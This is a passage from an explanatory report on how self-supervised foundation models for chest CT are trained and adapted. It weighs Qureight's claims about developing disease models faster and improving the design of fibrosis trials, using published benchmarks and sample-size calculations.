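where xᵢ is the true density of hidden voxel i, x̂ᵢ is the predicted density, and the sum runs over all n hidden voxels. On the scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum and an error of 0.2 adds 0.04, so large errors count for much more than small ones. *Structure is Supervision* (2025), which uses the method on chest X-rays, also calculates the loss over hidden blocks only. Copying the visible ones would teach the network little.

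Hiding three-quarters of the blocks makes the exercise harder. If only a few were missing, the network could do quite well by blending their neighbours. With so many missing, it has to use larger patterns, such as the way an airway continues and branches. Hiding the blocks also saves memory, because the 686 that remain form only a sixteenth as many pairs as the full 2,744. After pretraining, engineers usually discard the decoder and keep the encoder for later tasks.

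A network can become good at this exercise without learning much about disease. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *JECT*, call the problem the "context shortcut". Small nodules, for example, can appear in lungs that otherwise look normal, so the visible blocks give little clue that one is hidden. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is then a weighted average:

prediction = p × nodule + (1 − p) × normal lung

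where p is the probability of a nodule, given what is visible. If p is 2%, a nodule's density is 0.5 and normal lung's is 0.08, the best prediction is about 0.09, almost the same as normal lung. The network will be badly wrong when there is a nodule, but it can't reduce this error from the visible blocks, so the error doesn't teach it to recognise nodules.

The same problem affects joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), a newer method in which the network predicts an embedding of the hidden region instead of its densities. The network therefore does not have to reproduce noise, but the most likely embedding is still close to that of normal anatomy.

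The shortcut is probably less of a problem for fibrosis than for small nodules. According to Ko and colleagues' analysis, a network learns about an abnormality from the exercise when the visible part helps to predict the hidden part. Scarring in IPF usually spreads across neighbouring areas, so visible scarring is a good clue to hidden scarring. An early patch of scarring much smaller than a block would be more like a nodule.

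### Telling one scan from another

Contrastive learning does not require the network to rebuild anything. The software makes two altered views of one scan, perhaps by cropping it in different places, rotating it slightly or changing its brightness. The encoder turns each view into an embedding. Training then makes embeddings from the same scan more alike and embeddings from different scans less alike. A common loss for view i is

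Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s(i, i⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where i⁺ is the other view of the same scan, and k runs over i⁺ and the views of other scans. The function s measures the similarity of two embeddings, usually from −1 to 1, and the setting τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates similar scores.

Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each of three other scans, and τ is 0.5. The fraction inside the brackets is about 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. If its similarity with the partner were also 0.1, the fraction would fall to 0.25 and the loss would rise to 1.39. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, moving it from the second case towards the first.

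The choice of alterations matters because the network learns to ignore them. Large changes in brightness could make it less sensitive to density, which distinguishes scar from healthy lung. The method also treats two patients with the same disease as different, and it needs to hold several scans in memory at once.

CT-FM is a published model trained this way. According to *DALE-CT* (2026), it was trained on 148,394 whole-body CT scans without annotations. The network is a SegResNet, a convolutional design for segmentation. Training contrasts pieces of the same scan, which emphasizes distinguishing parts of the body more than distinguishing patients.

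Pai and Hadzic (2025) report in *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* that CT-FM outperformed baseline and leading models at segmenting the whole body, segmenting tumours, sorting head scans by urgency, and finding similar images. It also grouped regions by anatomy and recognised similar structures in different scans. Its results were consistent across repeat scans of the same patients, which is encouraging for trials. But none of the four groups of tasks involved measuring lung scarring.

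### Matching scans to reports

Radiologists write reports on most hospital scans as part of ordinary care, and developers can use these reports as free, if imprecise, labels. The usual method is contrastive learning with a report in place of the second view. One network turns the scan into an embedding, another does the same for the report, and training makes the embeddings of each scan and its own report more similar. Users can then compare a new scan with a sentence such as "there is honeycombing" without training a separate classifier.

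CT-CLIP, an early chest model of this kind, learned from 25,692 scans and their reports. Merlin, a model for abdominal scans, also learned from diagnosis codes in patients' health records. *ASAP* (2026) combines learning from reports with masked training, applied to the scan and the text together.

Reports lack the precision that a company selling measurements needs. "Mild fibrosis at both bases" gives the scar's rough location but not its volume in millilitres or its edges. *EXACT* (2026) criticises existing chest CT foundation models for relying on this kind of matching between scans and reports, which discards voxel-level spatial information. A model might match every report correctly and still be a poor starting point for measuring fibrosis.

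*A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) describes one way to keep that information. The model, HoloCT, has two branches, one for the scan as a whole and one for fine detail. Both feed a language model that answers questions about the scan. When a user asks where something is, the language model produces special markers, and a decoder combines these with the fine-detail features to draw a 3D outline. The developers converted labels from 73 public datasets into a common format, producing 2.8 million pairs of scans and outlines that cover 246 anatomical structures and 50 kinds of lesion. They did not have to relabel anything by hand, but the method still depends on outlines that experts had already drawn.

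### Making the network predict the report

JECT, which Ko and colleagues released in November 2026, combines JEPA with reports to counter the context shortcut. Its encoder represents a cube of 224 voxels per side on four successively coarser grids of blocks, from 56 × 56 × 56 down to 7 × 7 × 7. To limit computation, the network compares blocks only within small windows on the three finer grids, and compares all blocks only on the coarsest, which has 343. Repeated shrinking can average away a small nodule, so extra connections let each coarse block draw on the finer blocks inside it.

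During training, the software hides about half the scan. A predictor estimates the embeddings of the hidden regions, and its estimates are compared with those from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives the whole scan. The team also divides each report into 11 sections by anatomy and uses a separate language model to turn them into embeddings, which the predictor receives as extra input. In half of the training steps, the encoder must also predict the sections from the complete scan alone.

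To find out which use of the report mattered, the team trained versions of the model on a smaller set of 23,476 scans. They used the AUROC to measure how well each encoder's embeddings separated places with an abnormality from places without one. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal place scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on images alone gave 0.886, and adding the report as a hint gave 0.892. When the encoder also had to predict the report, the AUROC rose to 0.959. The hint helped the predictor fill in hidden abnormalities but did little to make the encoder learn them. For abnormalities under 14 millimetres, the AUROC was 0.768 without the report as a target and 0.882 with it.

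Another test covered 44 kinds of finding across whole scans. The average AUROC was about 0.81 for the complete JECT method, 0.77 for plain matching of scans and reports, and 0.70 for images alone. JECT ranked a scan's own report first out of 1,564 in 15.7% of cases, compared with 5.8% for plain matching. But plain matching was slightly better at judging whether a nodule was malignant.

The team then trained the full model on 173,185 chest scans from two institutions, using just two processors. It matched current CT foundation models in identifying findings, retrieving reports and grading nodules. After fine-tuning, it also matched specialised models in predicting the risk of lung cancer. These tests cover what a scan contains and roughly where, and do not show how accurately the model could measure an increase in scarring of a few percentage points.

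The published models were trained on widely differing amounts and types of data. *DALE-CT* provides the table's figures for CT-CLIP, COLIPRI and CT-FM, and *TotalFM* (2026) provides those for another model. A series is one set of slices, and a single examination can produce several series.

| Model | Training data | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 25,692 chest scans with reports | Matching scans to reports |
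| COLIPRI | About 97,000 chest scans, some with reports | Matching and writing reports, rebuilding hidden parts |
| CT-FM | 148,394 whole-body scans | Contrasting pieces of a scan |
| JECT | 173,185 chest scans | Predicting hidden regions and report sections |
| TotalFM | 280,000 CT series for pretraining, 140,000 for contrastive learning | Pretraining, then contrastive learning |
| HoloCT | 2.8 million pairs of scans and outlines | Answering questions and drawing outlines |

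### From research model to product

DeepHealth has already taken a product based on a chest foundation model through the FDA, although for X-rays. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported on 18 September that the company's Chest XRay software had received 510(k) clearance, a route for devices similar to one already on the market. The software helps doctors find and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). DeepHealth describes it as one of the first products of its kind to be cleared.

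An X-ray flattens the chest into one picture, so ribs, heart and lung overlap, and the volume of a patch of scar can't be measured. CT avoids this overlap, but the scans are far larger, and hospitals take fewer of them. Clearance for software that points out abnormalities on an X-ray is therefore only a loose precedent for Qureight, which wants to measure changes on CT precisely enough to judge a drug. It does show that regulators can clear a product for a specific use even if it is built on a broadly trained foundation model.

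Other companies announced foundation models for chest CT before Qureight did. Imaging Technology News' *Optellum Introduces Thorax CT Foundation Model for Real-World Precision Lung Care* (2025) describes one that will focus initially on lung cancer. Another, covered in AuntMinnie's *HOPPR launches foundation model for chest CT*, generates descriptions of findings throughout the chest. Qureight instead plans to use its model for trial measurements.

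### What Qureight has disclosed

The best public clue to Qureight's method is a job advert from 30 July 2026, the day after the company announced its funding. According to Qureight's *Senior Machine Learning Scientist* (2026), the person hired will contribute to "self-supervised pre-training of large foundation models for 3D vision". They will also train models for segmentation, classification and regression (predicting a number, such as future FVC). The results are intended as biomarkers for trial endpoints and for "enrichment", the selection of patients in whom a trial is more likely to detect an effect.

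The phrase "self-supervised" fits masked autoencoding, contrastive learning and JEPA equally well. It suggests that Qureight's model will learn mainly from scans, although it doesn't rule out using reports too. If the company doesn't use reports, Ko and colleagues' results suggest that its model may be weaker at recognising small abnormalities. This weakness could matter less for outlining large areas of scar, and CT-FM's results show that a model trained only on images can be good at segmentation.

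The project was under way before the new funding arrived. Qureight's *Data Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement first posted on 19 May, describes a role preparing scans for foundation models and scaling the company's systems to handle "millions of scans". That is the number of scans the systems are meant to handle, not the number Qureight has. Even one million would be almost six times as many as JECT's developers used.

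The hospital agreement with the most public detail is much smaller. In May 2023, University Hospitals Birmingham agreed to provide data from 2,000 patients with complex lung diseases, including anonymised CT scans, age and sex, lung function and blood results. If each patient had five scans, that would make 10,000 scans, which is less than half of CT-CLIP's training set, and it would take a hundred such agreements to reach a million.

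Birmingham's main attraction was the diversity of its patients, since most existing research data came from white Europeans. The agreement could help Qureight's model work for more people, but the company can use the data only for stated research purposes and must destroy it after five years, which would be around 2028. University Hospitals Birmingham does not specify whether those purposes include pretraining a general chest model, or whether Qureight could keep such a model after destroying the scans.

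The trust's list of data does not include radiologists' reports, so Qureight may be unable to use report matching with these patients. It could try the test results instead. *PaCX-MAE*, the X-ray model, has a separate encoder for laboratory measurements, and a chest CT model could similarly learn to connect scans with lung function.

*Qureight raises $8.5m to use AI* (Nowshin, 2024) reported that by April 2024 Qureight also had contracts with five NHS trusts, which shared anonymised data to improve its models in return for use of its platform. It had also signed a partnership with King Faisal Hospital in Saudi Arabia. Thillai told Nowshin that models that work in the UK might not work as well in the Middle East, Asia or the US. In January 2026, Qureight (2026) described a global network of data relationships with NHS trusts, hospital groups, contract research organisations and industry, but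 did not say how many patients or scans it covered.

The platform also holds scans from drug trials. These could be especially useful because trials often scan the same patient more than once, under a common protocol. But Qureight may not have the right to train on them, because patients consented to a particular study and the drug company running it may restrict other uses. Many of the scans also probably show fibrosis, the company's main business so far, whereas a general model needs many examples of other diseases and of healthy lungs.

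Public data could fill some of the gaps. CT-FM was trained on scans from the Imaging Data Commons, a public archive, and the trained CT-FM and JECT models have both been released. If a model's licence allows commercial use, Qureight could start with that model and continue pretraining it on the company's own scans, which would cost less than training one from scratch.

Since July, Qureight's visible progress has been in staff and premises. In August it announced a London office, which houses many of its new machine learning and data science employees. By then its total staff had grown from 15 to 60 in two years. Qureight's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* (2026), another advert from 30 July, describes the company as still building the engineering capability to train and deploy large 3D models reliably.

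Neither the two announcements nor the three adverts give the model's size or architecture, the number and origin of its training scans, or the mix of diseases in them. They also omit the exact pretraining task, the computing power involved and a completion date. Most importantly, they contain no test results, so outsiders cannot yet compare Qureight's model with CT-FM, JECT or the company's own existing tools.

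## Adapting a general chest model to a new disease

Qureight predicts that developing a disease model will take one or two months instead of about a year. That depends on how much of what a network learns in general training it can apply to a specific task. Manufacturing Chemist's *Qureight raises $20m Series B to expand AI imaging platform* says in the present tense that the foundation model "significantly reduces both the data requirement and the time needed", although the company is still building it. Neither that article nor The Next Web's gives an example of a disease model made this way or explains which steps the two figures cover. Outside researchers have tested the general idea on other organs and diseases, with mixed results.

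### How much of the network to retrain

The cheapest way to adapt a pretrained network is to freeze the encoder, leaving its weights as they are, and train only a small final layer. For a yes-or-no question about a whole scan, the layer calculates

p = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the scan's embedding, w is a list of weights, b is an offset, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the embedding has 768 numbers, training has to set only 769. Engineers can run each scan through the encoder once, store the embedding and do the rest on an ordinary computer. A few dozen labelled scans may be enough if the embeddings already separate sick from healthy patients. If the encoder has discarded the detail that distinguishes them, more labels won't bring it back.

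Segmentation assigns a label to every voxel, so a single small layer is rarely enough. Engineers can still freeze the encoder, but they have to train a decoder, which has many more weights and learns from outlined scans.

Another option is to insert small trainable parts into the frozen network. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a large table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

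where B and A are two thin tables. If W is 768 × 768, it holds 589,824 weights. If B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, they hold 12,288 between them, about 2% as many, and training changes only those. The computer still has to trace errors back through the network, so LoRA saves more memory than time. It also lets a company keep one general model and store a small file for each disease. Developers can mix the methods. For *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation*, the team adapted a competing model, HuluMed-32B, by applying LoRA to its language network and retraining everything else.

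Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A common training algorithm stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, the direction in which to change it, and two running averages. At four bytes each, these take 1.6 gigabytes for a network with 100 million weights, and the intermediate results for a 3D scan usually take far more. Full fine-tuning gives the network the most freedom to learn a new disease, but also to memorise quirks of a small labelled set. *An Open Multi-Center Whole-Body FDG PET/CT Foundation Model for Tumor Segmentation* (2026) reports that the larger version of its model consistently did worse than the base version, and attributes this to this kind of overfitting.

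*MUST-PET* (2026) compares ways of adapting one model to find tumours on PET/CT, which combines a CT scan with an image of a radioactive tracer that collects in tumours. The team fine-tuned the model on labelled scans from the AutoPET III dataset. On test scans from the same dataset, retraining the whole model gave the best Dice score (0.576), but training only the decoder found the largest share of lesions (79.4%). Training only the decoder also gave the best Dice score (0.601) on scans from a different dataset, Deep-PSMA. Leaving the encoder unchanged may preserve general knowledge that helps with unfamiliar scans, which would be useful to a company that receives scans from hundreds of hospitals.

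Engineers also have to match the new scans to the general model, and this can go wrong. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) reports poor segmentation results when scans were prepared with the same density scale as in pretraining, so the researchers switched to another scale. They also used 1-millimetre voxels for segmentation, which were closer to the resolution of the original scans, although most of the encoders they tested had learned from 2-millimetre voxels. The paper acknowledges that both mismatches may have lowered the scores.

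### Comparisons with training from scratch

To test Qureight's claim fairly, researchers need to compare a pretrained model with the best network a company could build without pretraining. For segmentation, that is often nnU-Net, a program that automatically chooses the preprocessing, U-Net shape and training settings to suit a labelled dataset. A weak baseline can make pretraining look better than it is. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) notes that its own U-Net, built with newer code, could beat older pretrained models even when trained from scratch.

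Many studies leave out nnU-Net. *GALA-3D* (2026) compares its model with eight other pretrained models and with networks that start from random weights, but excludes nnU-Net because it changes the architecture, preprocessing and training all at once. That makes sense for isolating the effect of pretraining, but a company choosing between a pretrained model and nnU-Net needs to know which works better, whatever the reason.

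The table shows Dice scores from *MUST-PET*, which does include nnU-Net, and from *nnFoundation* (2026), which compares pretrained and random starts as the share of labelled scans grows. It also shows average accuracies for outlining several organs, taken from *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026). In the first two papers, developers tested their own models, so they had an interest in good results.

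| Study | Target | Labelled scans for training | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nnFoundation* | Bowel | 10% | 0.636 | 0.568 |
| *nnFoundation* | Bowel | 20% | 0.688 | 0.684 |
| *nnFoundation* | Bowel | 50% | 0.760 | 0.716 |
| *nnFoundation* | Bowel | 100% | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| *nnFoundation* | Abdomen | 10% | 0.924 | 0.921 |
| *Benchmarking transferability* | Several organs | 100 scans | 0.85–0.87 | 0.82 |
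| *MUST-PET* | Tumours, AutoPET III | 100% | 0.576 | 0.566 (nnU-Net) |
| *MUST-PET* | Tumours, Deep-PSMA | 100% of AutoPET III | 0.601 | 0.561 (nnU-Net) |

Pretraining helped most on the bowel when labels were scarcest, but the gain almost vanished with 20% of the labels and returned with 50%. On the abdominal scans, it made little difference even with 10% of the labels, because the network trained from scratch already scored 0.921. The gain also depends on which model is used for comparison. On AutoPET III, the pretrained model beat a SwinUNETR trained from scratch by 0.050 but nnU-Net by only 0.010.

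For Qureight's schedule, the number of scans it can avoid labelling matters more than the final score. On the bowel, the pretrained network did worse with 10% of the labels than the network without pretraining did with 20%, and worse with 50% than that network did with all of them, so pretraining saved less than half the labelling. The PET/CT foundation model saved far more. When fine-tuned on 70 labelled scans, it was competitive with a network trained from scratch on 700.

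A network that starts from random weights has to learn even the basics, such as how lung differs from muscle, from the labelled scans. With enough scans it learns them, and pretraining helps less. The number needed depends on the target. *Benchmarking transferability* found that pretraining still clearly helped with lung tumours after fine-tuning on 350 cases, more than three times as many as for organs. Tumours vary in shape and position much more than a liver does, so each labelled example covers less of the variation in later scans.

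The benefit of pretraining also depends on the task, and should be greater for classification than for segmentation. A scan marked "asthma" or "no asthma" has one label, while an outlined scan with 224 voxels along each side has 11.2 million. Neighbouring voxels are so alike that the network learns far less from these labels than from 11.2 million separate examples, but it still learns much more than from a single label. Segmentation also needs a decoder, which engineers often have to train from random weights even when the encoder is pretrained.

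Some results fit this expectation. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) tested a model, TANGERINE, on classifying chest CT scans. One task was to recognise interstitial lung abnormalities, early changes that can precede fibrosis. TANGERINE did better with 10% of the labelled data than any comparison model did with all of it. But its main competitors were other foundation models, so the result is more useful for choosing a pretrained model than for deciding whether to use one.

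The broadest comparison contradicts the expectation. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 21 pretrained networks and trained two from scratch on the same 14 tasks. One of the two trained from scratch, a convolutional design called ResEncL, came second in estimating a person's age from a brain scan and third in estimating the time since a stroke. On both tasks it beat all seven networks of the same design pretrained on the team's main collection of head and neck images. The other, a transformer, came second in predicting survival. But the ResEncL trained from scratch ranked near the bottom in outlining brain arteries and kidneys with their tumours, tasks in which many labels per scan should have helped it.

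Seven different models came first on the nine segmentation tasks, and the best at outlining multiple sclerosis lesions came 21st at outlining brain arteries. Nine of the 14 tasks involved the brain and none involved the lungs, so the rankings may not apply to a chest model. Still, they give Qureight a reason to test each new disease separately, because a good result for scar would not guarantee a good one for airways.

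### What each new disease requires

In asthma, inflammation thickens the walls of the airways, and mucus can block them. Measuring a wall requires finding its inner and outer edges, which are very close together. In an airway with a channel 4 millimetres wide and a wall 1 millimetre thick, the wall takes up 56% of the cross-section. If the software places the outer edge a quarter of a millimetre too far out, the figure rises to 62%. That error is less than a fifth of the width of a voxel in Qureight's published fibrosis model, and a general model that has learned from 2-millimetre voxels would have even less detail. The smallest airways are too narrow to see on CT. Doctors can infer that they are blocked if air stays trapped in the lungs after the patient breathes out, but checking for this requires an extra scan.

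Mucus is hard to detect because a plug has about the same density as a blood vessel, and software that follows the air inside an airway may stop at the plug as if the airway had ended. Public sets of airway outlines mostly trace the air-filled channel, so they don't show where the plugs are. Radiologists usually score mucus by counting the lung segments that contain a plug, which gives a number per scan but no outline. Qureight would probably have to draw many of the plug outlines itself.

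Bronchiectasis is closer to what the company already measures. Radiologists recognise it when an airway is wider than the artery beside it, or fails to narrow towards the edge of the lung. Air8 and Vascul8 trace airways and vessels, so they could be a starting point, but the software must also pair each airway with the right artery and measure both at the same place. A change in the artery can make the ratio of their widths misleading. For example, an airway 6 millimetres wide beside a 4-millimetre artery has a ratio of 1.5, but if high blood pressure widens the artery to 5 millimetres, the ratio falls to 1.2 even though the airway has not improved. Fibrosis can also pull airways open, so a wide airway is not enough to identify the disease. Existing hospital labels are mostly scores for each lobe, which are too coarse to train a model to measure individual branches.

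Drug-induced lung toxicity may be the hardest of the four. The software has to find inflammation that was not there before treatment, often a hazy patch. Infection, fluid from a failing heart and spreading cancer can look the same, so doctors also consider when the patient took the drug, other test results and whether the patch clears after treatment stops. Labeling a scan correctly therefore requires a medical history and often a panel of experts. Cases are also scarce. If a drug harms the lungs of 5% of patients, a trial that gives it to 400 people yields 20 examples. Pretraining could help a network learn to outline the haze from few examples, but the network can't learn the cause from scans alone.

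Pulmonary hypertension has the best labels because doctors confirm it with right heart catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the right side of the heart and measure the pressure. Hospitals already hold these results for many patients who also have a CT scan, so developers can train a classifier without asking a radiologist to outline anything on the scans.

Measuring the disease on the scan still takes work. High pressure widens the main pulmonary artery and strains the right side of the heart, and small vessels further out can shrink or disappear. Total vessel volume, the measure in Qureight's 2024 paper, can miss this because growth in the large arteries may offset the loss of small ones. A useful model should separate vessels by size and distinguish arteries from veins. Labels that distinguish arteries from veins exist. In *PaSAL*, Eppink, Kervadec and colleagues (2026)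 trained an nnU-Net on two public datasets and reached Dice scores of 0.895 for arteries and 0.881 for veins on one of them. The heart is harder to outline on an ordinary chest scan because it moves during the scan and, without an injected dye, its chambers barely stand out from their walls.

Other groups are well ahead in pulmonary hypertension. In *AI-based pulmonary artery to ascending aorta ratio on non-contrast CT*, software compared the width of the main pulmonary artery with that of the aorta. In 97 patients, 62 of whom had pulmonary hypertension, it detected the disease with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for two people measuring by hand. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* describes automated models that outline the heart. In *A fully automated explainable predictive model*, Alnasser, Hokmabadi and colleagues (2025) used routine scans without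 dye to distinguish types of pulmonary hypertension by whether the problem begins before or after the lung's smallest vessels. Their patients came from a registry called ASPIRE, which is unrelated to the buloxibutid trial of the same name.

### Vascul8 after surgery for lung clots

Qureight's own evidence in pulmonary hypertension comes from its existing vessel model. In October 2025 the company announced a peer-reviewed study by Hakim Ghani, Joanna Pepke-Zaba and colleagues in the *American Journal of Respiratory Cell and Molecular Biology* on chronic thromboembolic pulmonary hypertension (CTEPH), in which old blood clots obstruct the arteries of the lungs. Surgeons can remove the clots, but blood pressure in those arteries stays high in some patients, and doctors use a catheter to identify them.

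The researchers ran Vascul8 on scans taken with an injected dye and measured how blood volume in the arteries and veins changed after surgery. According to Qureight, the results identified patients at high risk of residual pulmonary hypertension, so doctors could reserve the catheter test for them. The company's announcement gives neither the number of patients nor any measure of accuracy. Ghani and Pepke-Zaba work at Royal Papworth, where Qureight's founders met, and the company's chief scientist, Simon Walsh, is a co-author.

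Whether scans could safely replace some catheter tests depends on how many patients they would miss. *The value of vector ECG in predicting residual pulmonary hypertension* tested another possible replacement, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity, in 66 people who had had the same operation, 28 of whom still had pulmonary hypertension. Depending on the cut-off, the test could have avoided 15% to 48% of catheter procedures, but it would have missed up to 36% of those 28 patients, or about 10 people. Without similar figures for Vascul8, Qureight's statement that its model "will reduce the need" for the procedure is premature.

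The Vascul8 study supports the idea of reusing a model in a new disease, because Qureight had first published vessel measurements in lung fibrosis and vessels are worth measuring in CTEPH too. But the announcement does not describe any use of the foundation model, so the study provides no evidence that general pretraining makes development faster. The dye is another limit because it makes blood stand out, whereas arteries and veins look much more alike on the plain scans common in fibrosis trials.

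### Which stages could become shorter

A company needs access to scans before it can train a disease model. A general model may reduce how many it needs, but a hospital still has to approve the project, agree a contract and remove patients' names, which may take almost as long for 100 scans as for 1,000. The scans already on Qureight's platform could help if the company is allowed to train on them, but they could also help without a foundation model.

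Pretraining could save the most time on labelling. At Thillai's estimate of seven or eight hours per scan, one radiologist working 37.5 hours a week would take about 60 weeks to outline 300 scans from scratch. If pretraining cut the number of scans to outline tenfold, as in the best PET/CT result, it would take six weeks. Those times happen to be close to Qureight's figures of a year and one to two months. If pretraining saved less than half the labels, as it did for the bowel, the work would still take more than 30 weeks.

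The company also needs labelled scans for testing, and pretraining doesn't reduce that number. Labelling another 100 scans for testing would add 20 weeks to either route, bringing the totals to 80 and 26 weeks. Development would then be only about three times as fast, despite the tenfold saving on training scans. Sharing the work among several radiologists, or having them correct a model's drafts, would shorten both routes. However, radiologists should ideally outline the test scans without seeing a draft, so that the model's mistakes don't end up in the outlines used to test it.

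Training takes up a smaller part of the year. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training* describes two schedules for fine-tuning within nnU-Net, one of 250,000 steps and one of 37,500. The shorter schedule needs about a seventh as many steps, but even the longer one usually takes only days. The time saved adds up if engineers train dozens of versions. Existing tools for preparing scans and running experiments would help them whichever route they chose.

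Validation, which tests whether the finished model works on new patients and at new hospitals, is difficult to shorten. A model may do well on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training scans but worse elsewhere, where scanners and patients differ, so a company that tested it only on patients from those hospitals could greatly overestimate how well it works. For a drug trial, Qureight also has to show that repeat scans give consistent measurements and that changes in those measurements matter to patients.

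A general model can make validation harder because its training set may contain scans that the company later wants to use for testing. Testing on those scans would inflate the score. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* reports a related problem with a competing model, VoxTell, whose training labels overlapped with the test set. Qureight would need to set aside test patients for every planned disease before pretraining begins, or find new patients later.

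Regulators assess a product for a particular use, as the FDA did with DeepHealth's X-ray software, so documentation for one disease does not cover another. Qureight could reuse its description of the general model and its training data. But if it later updated the general model, it would have to recheck each disease model that adopted the new version, or keep old versions running until the trials using them ended.

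The one or two months also seem to exclude the time needed to build the general model. Four disease models developed one after another would take about four years at a year each, or four to eight months at Qureight's predicted speed. The general model would save time overall if the company could build it in less than about three and a half years. If labelling and validation kept each disease model at six months, the four would take two years, and the company would have to build the general model in less than two years to save any time.

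## How scan measurements could make trials smaller or shorter

A model for a new disease is useful to a drug company only if the model's measurements improve a trial. In IPF, scan measurements have to do better than FVC.

### The case for and against FVC

In Proch's *New Imaging Approach Could Improve IPF Trial Design*, an interview from October 2026, the chest physician Peter George explained why trials use FVC. Counting deaths would be more convincing, but too few patients die during a 52-week trial. Trials therefore use FVC as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that regulators accept in place of how patients feel, function or survive because it predicts those outcomes. George called it well validated and fairly reproducible, and said that changes in it correlate with long-term mortality. Pinching (2026) notes in *Qureight calls for fibrosis burden to lead imaging biomarkers* that FVC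 has also supported the approval of several drugs. The test is quick and uses no X-rays, so staff can repeat it at many visits, which helps average out errors.

George's main criticisms were that FVC depends on effort and varies from day to day and between laboratories. A patient who is tired or has a cough may blow out less air than he did a week earlier, even though his scarring hasn't changed. FVC is also a single figure for both lungs, so it can't show where the disease is changing or distinguish fibrosis from other causes of lost volume.

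He added that a drug's effect on FVC may take many months to become statistically detectable, especially now that many patients already take drugs that slow the decline. This is a particular problem in Phase 2 trials, which he said typically last 12 to 26 weeks. A company may have to decide whether to pay for a Phase 3 trial before FVC has had much time to fall.

George is senior medical director at Brainomix, a competitor of Qureight, according to pharmaphorum's *Brainomix AI lends weight to Endeavor Bio's IPF trial data* (2026), so he has an interest in scans being used instead of FVC. His criticisms of FVC are reasonable, but they don't show that scans do better. Scans have errors too, including some caused by uneven breaths.

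### How many patients a trial needs

The usual formula for a trial with two equal groups, or arms, is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of patients per arm and d is the effect size. The effect size is the difference between the average changes in the two arms, divided by the standard deviation of the changes among patients.

The figure 1.96 is the standard threshold, in standard errors, for ruling out chance. A standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces between two averages. If a drug does nothing, the difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, in only 5% of trials.

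The figure 0.84 sets the trial's power, its probability of detecting a real effect. If the true effect were 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would fall below the significance threshold by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of trials would exceed the threshold. The formula includes a 2 because both averages contain chance error, and it squares the other terms because this error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients.

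The numerator of the formula is 15.68, so a trial needs 63 patients per arm to detect an effect size of 0.5 and 251 to detect one of 0.25. By this formula, ALOFT-IPF, with about 420 patients per arm, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.19.

A more precise measurement reduces the spread in the results, so a trial needs fewer patients. Suppose a drug prevents 100 millilitres of FVC loss over a year, patients' true changes have a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, and measurement error adds a standard deviation of 150. The combined standard deviation is 250 (√(200² + 150²)), so the effect size is 0.4 and each arm needs 98 patients. Removing all the measurement error would raise the effect size to 0.5 and reduce the number to 63 per arm. The remaining spread comes from real differences in how fast patients decline. To need fewer than 63, the trial would have to measure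 something that the drug affects more strongly than FVC.

Precision matters more in a shorter trial. After six months, the same drug might have prevented only 50 millilitres of loss. If patients' true changes also varied half as much, but measurement error stayed at 150 millilitres, each arm would need 204 patients. With no measurement error, each arm would still need only 63, so in this example measurement error is the whole reason the shorter trial needs more people.

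### Qureight's analysis of the taladegib trial

Qureight has applied its tools to ENV-IPF-101, a Phase 2a trial of Endeavor BioMedicines' pill taladegib (ENV-101). The drug blocks the Hedgehog signalling pathway, which helps activate the cells that make scar tissue. HCPLive's *Taladegib Shows Potential to Improve FVC in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) gives the main results. The investigators randomly assigned 41 patients in five countries to taladegib or placebo for 12 weeks, and none of them took another IPF drug. As a percentage of the predicted value, FVC rose by 1.9 points on taladegib and fell by 1.3 on placebo. The estimated difference was 3.95 points (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 7.60), presumably after adjustment for differences between the groups.

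Researchers from Qureight and Endeavor later analysed pairs of scans from 34 of the patients, 16 on taladegib and 18 on placebo. They planned this post hoc analysis after the trial. The table combines results from AJMC with the effect size for fibrosis from ConsultantLive's *Phase 2a Data Highlight Effects of Taladegib (ENV-101) on Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. It omits minus signs from the effect sizes because only their size matters here. The last two columns show the formula's results for each effect size and for the ends of its 95% confidence interval.

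| Measurement | Taladegib | Placebo | P value | Effect size | Patients per arm | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVC, % of predicted | Improved relative to placebo | – | 0.03 | 0.78 | 26 | 8 to about 2,400 |
| Lung volume (Lung8) | +142 mL | −113 mL | 0.014 | 0.87 | 21 | 7 to about 570 |
| Vessel volume (Vascul8) | −0.25 points | +0.07 points | 0.0007 | 1.28 | 10 | 4 to 54 |
| Fibrosis extent (Fibr8) | −1.32 points | +1.32 points | 0.063 | 0.64 | 39 | 9 to no upper limit |

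The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If the table's figures are taken at face value, a trial using lung volume instead of FVC would need 21 patients per arm instead of 26, about a fifth fewer.

The ranges are wide because 34 patients are too few to measure an effect size accurately. Its standard error is approximately

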